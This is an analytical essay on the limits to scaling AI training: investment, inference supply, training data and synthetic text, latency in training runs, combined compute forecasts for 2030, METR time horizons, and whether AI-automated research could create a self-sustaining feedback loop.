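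So far, companies have signed for new capacity without waiting for their last sites to earn back their cost. Spending on compute at both OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the 2.2-fold trend that Edelman and Ho expected to slow. Some construction has also been faster than expected. Edelman and Ho used Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now lists its completion as 2028. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

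This evidence doesn't refute the argument, because most of the delay in the table comes at scales above $100 billion, where developers need new chip factories. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that their estimate is rough. At one point they use eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and they consider four months plausible. With four months and no accumulation, growth would fall only from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold a year. Laboratories can also move chips from other work to training, so a slowdown in construction might not show up in the largest models until 2027.

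### A possible shortage of inference compute

Whether investors keep paying depends on demand for what the chips produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold.

For supply, Epoch AI modelled how fast Nvidia's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could serve Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusted the results to match measured speeds. The answer was between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mostly on how much text each request contains. For the level of demand, it took software engineers who use AI daily and assumed that they all used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple. This gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. If supply is S and demand is D, they meet after

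t = ln(S/D) / ln(10/3.4)

years. The table counts from the end of 2025.

| Length of each request | Supply per second | Shortage if demand was 200 million | Shortage if demand was 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | After 4.3 years | After 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | After 3.2 years | After 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | After 10 months | Already |

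Blackwell chips made up only about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the rest were equally good at this work, every date would be about ten months later. The higher estimate of demand is also hard to believe. It assumes that about 14 million engineers each use $300 of tokens a day, the amount Apple reportedly allows some of its staff. Their tokens would cost more than a trillion dollars a year.

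A different problem with the tenfold growth rate is that it comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers served, so they evidently had enough capacity. They could increase output so quickly partly because many of those tokens came from smaller or more efficient models. Epoch AI doesn't know the mix of models behind the totals, and prices changed over the same period. The estimate is better evidence for a shortage of the largest models for long tasks than for a shortage of AI in general.

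In such a shortage, the price of tokens from the best models would rise until some buyers gave up or switched to smaller models. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at peak hours. Higher prices would raise the revenue from each chip, making the next data centre easier to finance. Severe shortages of compute and investment are therefore unlikely to occur together for long. Chip rental prices rose in 2026. A sustained fall while construction continued would be an early sign that demand, and then financing, was becoming the tighter limit.

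## Limits on training data and on the speed of training

A developer with enough chips, power and money for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still need enough data. It would also need enough time, because the steps of the run have to happen one after another.

### How many tokens a larger run needs

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can make the model larger only by training it on fewer tokens. The best split is the one where 1 per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, this happens when

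α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio is D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the compute budget. With α = 0.35 and B/A = 2.85, the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's.

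Putting 20 tokens per parameter into the formula for training compute gives

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6).

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore use about 820 trillion tokens and a model with 41 trillion parameters. The largest dataset any developer had disclosed by 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other researchers also found that tokens and parameters should grow together, but that the best ratio is lower with higher-quality data. But developers often choose a higher ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. At five times the usual ratio, the same compute would need √5 times as much data, or about 1,800 trillion tokens.

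### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much public text people have written. The 2024 revision multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. The average comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. At four bytes per token, the total is about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion.

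| Source of text | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

They then judged that developers could use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without hurting performance, because much of it is repetitive or badly written. They also counted training on the usable text several times as equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. That is enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030.

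Villalobos and colleagues expected a single run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. If the stock grows by 5 per cent a year, the datasets catch up with it after

ln(400/10) / ln(2.4/1.05) ≈ 4.5 years.

The interval for the indexed web spans a factor of 16, but this changes the date by only about three and a half years because the datasets grow so fast.

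More recent data barely change the median date. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year and still expected that human text might run out before 2030. The largest known run, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock, if all its compute had gone into ordinary training on text. Training compute would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028 if it grew fivefold a year, or in mid-2030 if it grew only 2.5-fold a year, like the supply of chips.

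The date when the stock of human text might run out matters less now, because developers spend part of their training compute on teaching models to reason, which takes little of that text. Training runs can therefore grow without using up the stock.

### What a shortage of text would cost

A developer that runs out of text can still train a larger model on the same text. This is less efficient, and the scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much less. The table assumes 400 trillion effective tokens and an exponent of 0.35 for both parameters and data. The last column shows the size of the run that would reach the same loss if text were plentiful.

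| Compute used | Tokens wanted | Equivalent run with plentiful text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 820 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2,600 trillion | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 8,200 trillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The first run has only half the text it needs, but this harms its performance no more than losing 16 per cent of its compute would. The third run in effect wastes 93 per cent of its compute. However large its model, it could do no better than a run of about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with plentiful text. A shortage of human text would therefore barely affect a run of the size projected for 2030, but much larger runs would gain little from their extra compute. These figures are rough, because the calculation applies a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters to models thousands of times larger.

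### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from reading the same text again. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes their result as a sum in which each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction q of the previous one. In total, n passes over U tokens are worth

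U · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found useful gains up to about 16 passes, which corresponds to a q of about 0.94.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.5 times |
| No limit | 17 times |

Four passes over the same text are thus almost as good as four times as much text. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the compute but increases the equivalent amount of new text by less than half. The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes. Some models, including one trained on its data 44 times, got worse partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss.

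Villalobos and colleagues already count a three- to fivefold gain from repetition in their effective stock, so a forecaster can't add the whole gain again. The type of model may also matter, since the 2025 study found that diffusion models, which learn to restore missing words anywhere in a text, do better than next-token models when data are scarce.

### Images, video and private text

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. These are hard to convert into an equivalent amount of text, and Epoch AI's central guess was 22 tokens per image or second of video, with a range from 2 to 290. At 22 tokens, images and video would add 440 trillion tokens to a text stock of about 500 trillion. That would nearly double the total data and allow about 3.5 times as much compute. Epoch AI gave a figure of ten times as much compute, which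 would require the data to triple. In 2025 it thought images and video might increase the stock tenfold or more.

These conversions measure the number of tokens, not how much a model learns from them. Video of a street may teach a model how traffic moves but little about contract law. Epoch AI notes that combining speech with text has improved performance in some cases, but that little research exists on how well learning carries over from one kind of data to another. Images and video are therefore more certain to improve models' visual skills than to replace missing text.

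Private messages and closed social media platforms hold more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but doing so would seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of it. They also calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words of new text a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

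### Text written by models

Models can write text much faster than people can. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The value of such text for training depends on whether a model can learn anything from it that the model that wrote it hadn't already learned.

One way is to have the older model use more compute per token than the new one will need. Epoch AI considers a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. If the current model has N parameters, the new one would have √10 × N, and training it would take about 19N operations per token. The current model normally takes 2N operations to generate a token. If it writes step by step and uses ten times that, or 20N, its text may be as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the data would therefore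 take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling is only about five months of growth. But when Epoch AI made this calculation, nobody had shown that the method works for the main training of a leading model.

The main risk is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears once in every million human sentences, and a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes a million sentences for the next model to learn from. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of appearing in none of them, in which case the next model never sees it. If each new model learns only from the previous one's million sentences, the chance that the phrase has disappeared reaches 84 per cent after ten generations.

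Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training of this kind made outputs more uniform and less realistic, and others in which it worsened the returns to scaling. They also cite evidence that mixing in human text reduces the damage. In the example, a phrase can't disappear for good if every model also trains on the original sentences. Collapse is therefore a serious problem mainly for developers that replace human text instead of adding to it. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the latest leading models were widely believed to rely heavily on synthetic data already. If so, the models' continued improvement is evidence that developers can avoid collapse in practice, though the developers disclose too little to show how.

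### Tasks that a program can check

Synthetic data work best when a program can reject the mistakes. If a model solves a programming problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one correct solution. The developer runs tests on all of them and trains the model on those that pass, so the model learns from work that is better than its average. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone.

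Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also needs very little human text, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. But it needs problems of the right difficulty, because a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked answers to become more valuable. Developers may therefore shift from needing more text to needing more experts who can write such problems. Ord expects reinforcement learning to need a growing amount of compute as well.

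A common objection is that checkable tasks cover only part of what people want from AI. A program can test whether code runs, but it can't easily test whether a business plan is sensible or a research question is worth asking. Epoch AI replies that judging work is often easier than producing it, even for stories and research papers, so a model could act as the judge.

This reply is weakest for hard tasks. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 5 per cent of the bad ones. If 10 per cent of the answers are good, 31 per cent of those accepted are bad. If only 1 per cent are good, as on a harder task, the same judge accepts training data that is 83 per cent bad. Generating more answers doesn't help, because it adds good and bad ones in the same proportion.

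Skills learned on checkable tasks may still carry over to other work. Epoch AI is uncertain how broad and lasting the benefits of synthetic data will be. It also cites early evidence on whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it didn't already have. If the benefits stay narrow, AI will keep improving at mathematics and programming while progress on other work slows. METR's time horizon would be slow to reflect that slowdown, because it is measured mainly on tasks that a program can score.

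### Why more chips can't always speed up a run

In each step of training, the chips pass a batch of text forwards through the model's layers and backwards again, combine their results and adjust the parameters. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it can't start until they are ready. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the previous one. More chips can share the work of a single layer, but they can't remove the wait between layers.

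Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a run these delays allow. They assume a run of three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 20 tokens per parameter and a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, two forwards and two backwards. They allow 9 microseconds for each one, about half to start the multiplication and half to exchange results between chips. The largest possible run then follows in a few steps:

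1. One training step takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. That is the right amount for a model with about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, so the run uses about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A run more than about 100 times the size of the one projected for 2030 wouldn't finish in three months on any number of chips. This ceiling depends on the square of the batch size, the run's length and the delay, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. Epoch AI assumed larger batches and a longer run but also longer delays, and got a similar range, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

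Efficiency starts to fall much earlier because of limited bandwidth. When developers spread a run over more chips, each chip works on smaller pieces of the matrices. Halving every side of a piece divides the arithmetic by eight but the data to be moved by only four, so the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that H100s in ordinary clusters would fall below 80 per cent of their normal efficiency in three-month runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, runs would reach that size in late 2027.

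Beyond that threshold, extra chips still speed up the run, but each adds less. In their simplified formula, the threshold rises with the square of the run's length, so the 216-day run that Epoch AI assumed for 2030 could reach about 10²⁹ FLOP at good efficiency. A two-month run, reportedly now the usual length for leading runs, could reach only about 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Larger batches and faster links

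The obvious remedy is to put more text into each step, so that the run needs fewer steps. Each batch gives the training program a noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate. Once the estimate is good, further accuracy hardly matters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation in which the improvement from one step is

maximum improvement / (1 + b₀/b),

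where b is the batch size and b₀ is the critical batch size, which depends on the model. A batch a tenth of the critical size gives 9 per cent of the maximum, and doubling it gives 17 per cent, nearly twice as much. At the critical size a step gives 50 per cent, and doubling the batch raises this only to 67 per cent. The developer then pays for twice as much computation per step and gets a third more improvement.

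The critical size grows as models improve, because it takes more examples to find the remaining errors of a good model. This growth rate affects the calculation more than anything else. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, based on a theoretical argument, that the critical size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek reported growth close to the cube root, though many of their models were small for the amount of text they trained on. The table shows how large three-month runs on H100s could get before efficiency falls below 80 per cent of normal.

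| Change | Largest efficient run |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips, not just within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Critical batch size grows with the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Faster links alone would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic. Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers. Halving the number of layers would raise the latency ceiling fourfold, if the model performed as well. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but a model trained without those layers from the start might not learn as well.

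Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a different delay, which these calculations leave out. If a model works on a task for a day before a program scores the result, a 90-day run has time for only 90 rounds that each build on what the model learned in the previous one. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

### The speed limit is physical and the data limit is not

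Signals and computations take time, and no amount of money can reduce that time to zero, so the speed of training has a physical limit. The delay of 9 microseconds is well above the physical minimum, since light in an optical fibre travels almost two kilometres in that time. Most of the delay comes from starting computations and handling messages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers could cut it more than tenfold with anything like present technology, because a tenfold cut would leave it only a few times longer than a chip takes to read its own memory. The number of steps that must happen in sequence depends on the training method, so a better method could raise the limit without any change in the hardware.

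Chips and disks could store far more text than people have written, so hardware doesn't physically limit the supply of training data. The supply is small because people write slowly, much of what they write is of little use for training, and they keep much of the rest private. Running out of text would make further training less efficient but wouldn't stop it, and developers can partly replace text with compute wherever they can check the results. The limit on data is therefore mostly the price of that compute, except on tasks that nobody knows how to check.

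## Turning input limits into a dated forecast of capability

The limits on power, chips, data and training speed are measured in different units. To combine them, a forecaster converts each limit into the largest training run it would allow by a given date. The smallest of these runs sets the overall limit, because a developer with more chips than it can power can't use them all. A second calculation must then convert that amount of compute into a level of capability.

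### Converting every limit into FLOP

Epoch AI did the first calculation in its 2024 report. For power, it multiplied the gigawatts that one company could devote to a single training run by the length of the run and the efficiency of the chips. It calculated the limit from chip supply in much the same way, assuming that production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that each year's chips would be 44 per cent faster than the last.

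| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power at several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within a training step | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

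Comparing only the central estimates would give too high an answer, because the smallest of several uncertain limits is usually below the central estimate for any one of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of having enough power for a certain training run, and a 50 per cent chance of having enough chips. If the two are independent, the chance of having enough of both is only 25 per cent.

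Epoch AI therefore gave each uncertain quantity a probability distribution and calculated the limits together. It also assumed that some quantities rise and fall together, since a company that invests heavily in chips will probably invest in power too. It set the correlation between growth in power and growth in chip production at 0.5. If the two limits themselves had that correlation, the 25 per cent would rise to 34 per cent.

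Epoch AI's appendix lists a correlation of +0.5 between growth in power and the length of training runs, but the sign looks wrong. Epoch AI reasons that developers short of power would train for longer, which implies a negative correlation. If the calculation used the positive value, the range of results is too wide, although correcting the sign should change the central result little.

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit to bind and chips the second. This is below its central estimates for both limits. The 8 gigawatts it thought one company could obtain would support about 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the chip supply would support 9 × 10²⁹.

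The result is nearly the same as extending the old trend. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI had found that the limits would just about allow the trend to continue, but this did not show that anyone would pay for it.

### What Epoch AI changed in 2025

In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, starting from the trends and checking whether any limit gives a strong enough reason to expect them to break before 2030. It finds no such limit, and projects that the largest training runs will use about 10²⁹ FLOP by then, on clusters that cost around $200 billion.

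The projected run is half the size of the earlier one but needs more power, about 10 gigawatts instead of 6. The 2024 calculation assumed that runs would become three times as long. By 2025 they seemed to have stopped getting longer, and a shorter run needs more chips working at once.

Investment also went from a minor part of the analysis to a central one, and Epoch AI now treats it as a key uncertainty. Epoch AI says that automating AI research could make progress faster than projected.

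The headline figures are rough. Epoch AI describes the models of 2030 as using 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. This matches 10²⁹ FLOP only if the 2025 models used 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶.

To forecast capability, the report extrapolates scores on benchmarks where models have already begun to improve. It projected that models would solve a standard set of software problems in 2026 and could solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. The FrontierMath forecast proved slightly cautious. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026. The method can't predict when models will solve tasks on which they have made no progress, and Epoch AI says it can't predict when AI will match people at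 every kind of mental work.

### Whether training is on course for 2030

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, is still the largest run with a published estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also note that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Getting from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029 means growing 400-fold in four and a half years, or

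400^(1/4.5) ≈ 3.8-fold a year.

| Growth per year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ | Early 2032 |
| 3.8-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | End of 2029 |
| 5-fold | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ | Early 2029 |

At the end of 2026, the first two rows differ by a factor of less than two. Outsiders infer training compute from spending and chips, and their estimates could easily be wrong by that much, so they can't yet tell which row the industry is following.

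Neither 2.5-fold nor fivefold growth is likely to last for the whole period. Training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips while the leading laboratories take a larger share of that supply, but by around 2028 there could be no chips left to take from other companies. If growth stays at fivefold until the end of 2027 and then falls to 2.5-fold, the largest training run at the end of 2029 uses about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If growth slows a year earlier, that run uses 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

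Two quite different methods therefore both put a run of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP within reach by 2030. On Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 5 gigawatts for seven months, somewhat more power than the two campuses OpenAI is due to use in 2028 will have. A run of a few times 10²⁸ FLOP is just as plausible if investors become more cautious or runs stay at two months.

### From compute to the time horizon

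Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link compute to METR's time horizon. They conclude that if compute grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), the horizon also grows half as fast. The argument takes four steps, in which g stands for the growth rate of the quantity beside it:

1. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, then g(Y) = γ · (g(C) + g(A)).
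2. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how much harder ideas become to find.
3. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if A^(−β) · E^λ stays constant. This requires g(A) = (λ/β) · g(E). With compute growing as fast as it has, efficiency settles into this rate within months.
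4. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g. The horizon then grows at γ · (1 + λ/β) · g.

This gives a forecast only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was constant from 2019 to 2025 because OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over that period. They then assume it will stay constant.

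They estimate γ at 0.454 and, using other work on OpenAI, λ/β at about 0.95. These values imply that the horizon's exponential growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should grow 3.4-fold a year, close to the annual growth of 3.6-fold that METR measured for the whole period since 2019.

This agreement is weak evidence for the argument, because when everything grows exponentially, the horizon is proportional in this sense to any other growing input, including the number of researchers. METR's estimates for the period since 2023 also imply much faster growth than 3.6-fold, so the first of the two facts may no longer hold. Reasoning models could explain the faster growth, but the argument doesn't account for one-off gains of that kind.

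### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on dates. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and the developers trained every size within a family by nearly the same methods. Efficiency is therefore constant within a family, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families.

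Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured some Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same text instead of giving the larger ones more. After they corrected for this, the slope explained 94.9 per cent of the variation.

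The data span about four orders of magnitude in compute, but they come from only two model families, both from before reasoning training became widespread. Some flattening remained after the correction, and a curve that allows for it fitted even better, at 97.2 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. It supports the link between compute and the horizon for a fixed method, but it doesn't address their other main claim, that better methods come only from more experiments.

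They checked that claim by adding human researchers to the formula. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The cut is smaller if staff grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth in researchers. If compute had been growing fourfold, the same formula gives a cut of about 36 per cent.

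### How a slowdown delays each milestone

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as The Information reported them. Under these plans, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would complete half of all one-month tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. They would complete 80 per cent of these tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

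The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose progress continues at full speed for two years and then at half speed. A milestone three years away on the old trend would take four years, and one six years away would take ten. The flattening that Whitfill and colleagues saw in the two families would lengthen the delays further. When they allowed for it, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

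Newer models have exceeded the horizon this forecast starts from. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would pass one month of work (167 hours) in mid-2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's plans would come too late to delay that milestone, though it would still delay longer horizons.

A slowdown could also start sooner. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing. The doubling time of the horizon lengthens in proportion to the ratio of the logarithms:

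4 months × ln 4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 6 months.

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Milestone at 50% success | Compute keeps growing fourfold | Growth falls at once | Growth falls after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week (40 hours) | 5 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 14 months | 20 months | 14 months |
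| One year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 42 months | 36 months |

The gap between 14 and 20 months depends on the assumption that better methods require more compute. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, the doubling time would lengthen only to 4.9 months, and AI would reach one-month tasks in about 17 months. These differences are smaller than the error margin from past technologies, which for a trend like METR's was about 0.8 years of growth in a forecast one year ahead. The calculation is more useful for later milestones, and for working out whether news about chips or spending should move a forecast earlier or later.

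### AI systems that speed up AI research

The strongest objection to this approach is that it treats compute as the only source of better methods. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, efficiency might improve faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their second step rules this out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this could happen because automated research could produce improvements quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding them.

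Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which makes the return 1.
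- **The effect of better methods on capability** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- **The effect of capability on research** is the percentage by which research productivity rises for each point on the index.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the third quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

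At 9 per cent the loop has a strength of about 0.6. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent through more capable AI researchers, which leads to another 0.35 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. Feedback below the threshold can speed up progress a great deal, but it multiplies the effect of outside inputs, so a slowdown in compute would still slow progress. Only above the threshold would capability no longer depend on growing hardware.

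The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues' formula calculates it from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, because laboratories run so many AI agents.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
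| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 11% |

In the second row, the 9 per cent estimate is above the threshold. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on two growth rates that laboratories could measure but mostly don't publish.

Even a strong feedback loop may run out of improvements to make. If the part of a program that AI agents can improve already runs at half its maximum speed, they can at most double its speed. Progress also stalls if they can improve only one of two necessary processes. Suppose each process takes half the compute, and agents cut the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. Total compute use falls by only 45 per cent, and even eliminating that process's compute use entirely would only halve the total. Agents may also need large experiments to find out which of their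 ideas work, and the evidence on how far extra researchers can replace compute is inconclusive.

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, while its other abilities grow at the old pace.

In a METR (2026) note, two of the researchers behind the calculation call it very loose. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of them, Whitfill, had excluded such an acceleration by assumption in an earlier forecast.

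### What the laboratories have measured

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Cunningham and colleagues say Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The index rose by roughly 30 points over a comparable two-year period. Even if every extra line counted as extra research, the gain in research would be about 7 per cent per index point, below the 15 per cent threshold.

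Estimates of productivity itself are lower. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a gain of roughly 4x, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4x to 2x. Both figures are based on people's estimates of their own productivity.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That would buy about four hours of an expert's time at the $150 an hour METR uses in its cost comparisons. But spending is an input, and a laboratory that pays little for its own chips may use agents heavily long before they are worth the market price.

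Direct tests of research show much less. In the public contest on which METR tested AI agents, people had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps, according to The Decoder. That is an average of 4.4 per cent per step, compared with gains of 1 to 1.5 per cent from the two best AI agents. The agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the remaining improvements were probably harder to find. This fits the argument of *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. So far the agents have mostly picked the low-hanging fruit, and a burst of easy improvements can look like a lasting acceleration until they run out.

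Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that horizons on real research tasks barely followed METR's trend, which also suggests that the feedback is weak. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite, because the company's models have gained index points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Both findings cover a year or less, and both could be true if AI is improving quickly on tasks with clear scores and slowly on the open-ended parts of research.

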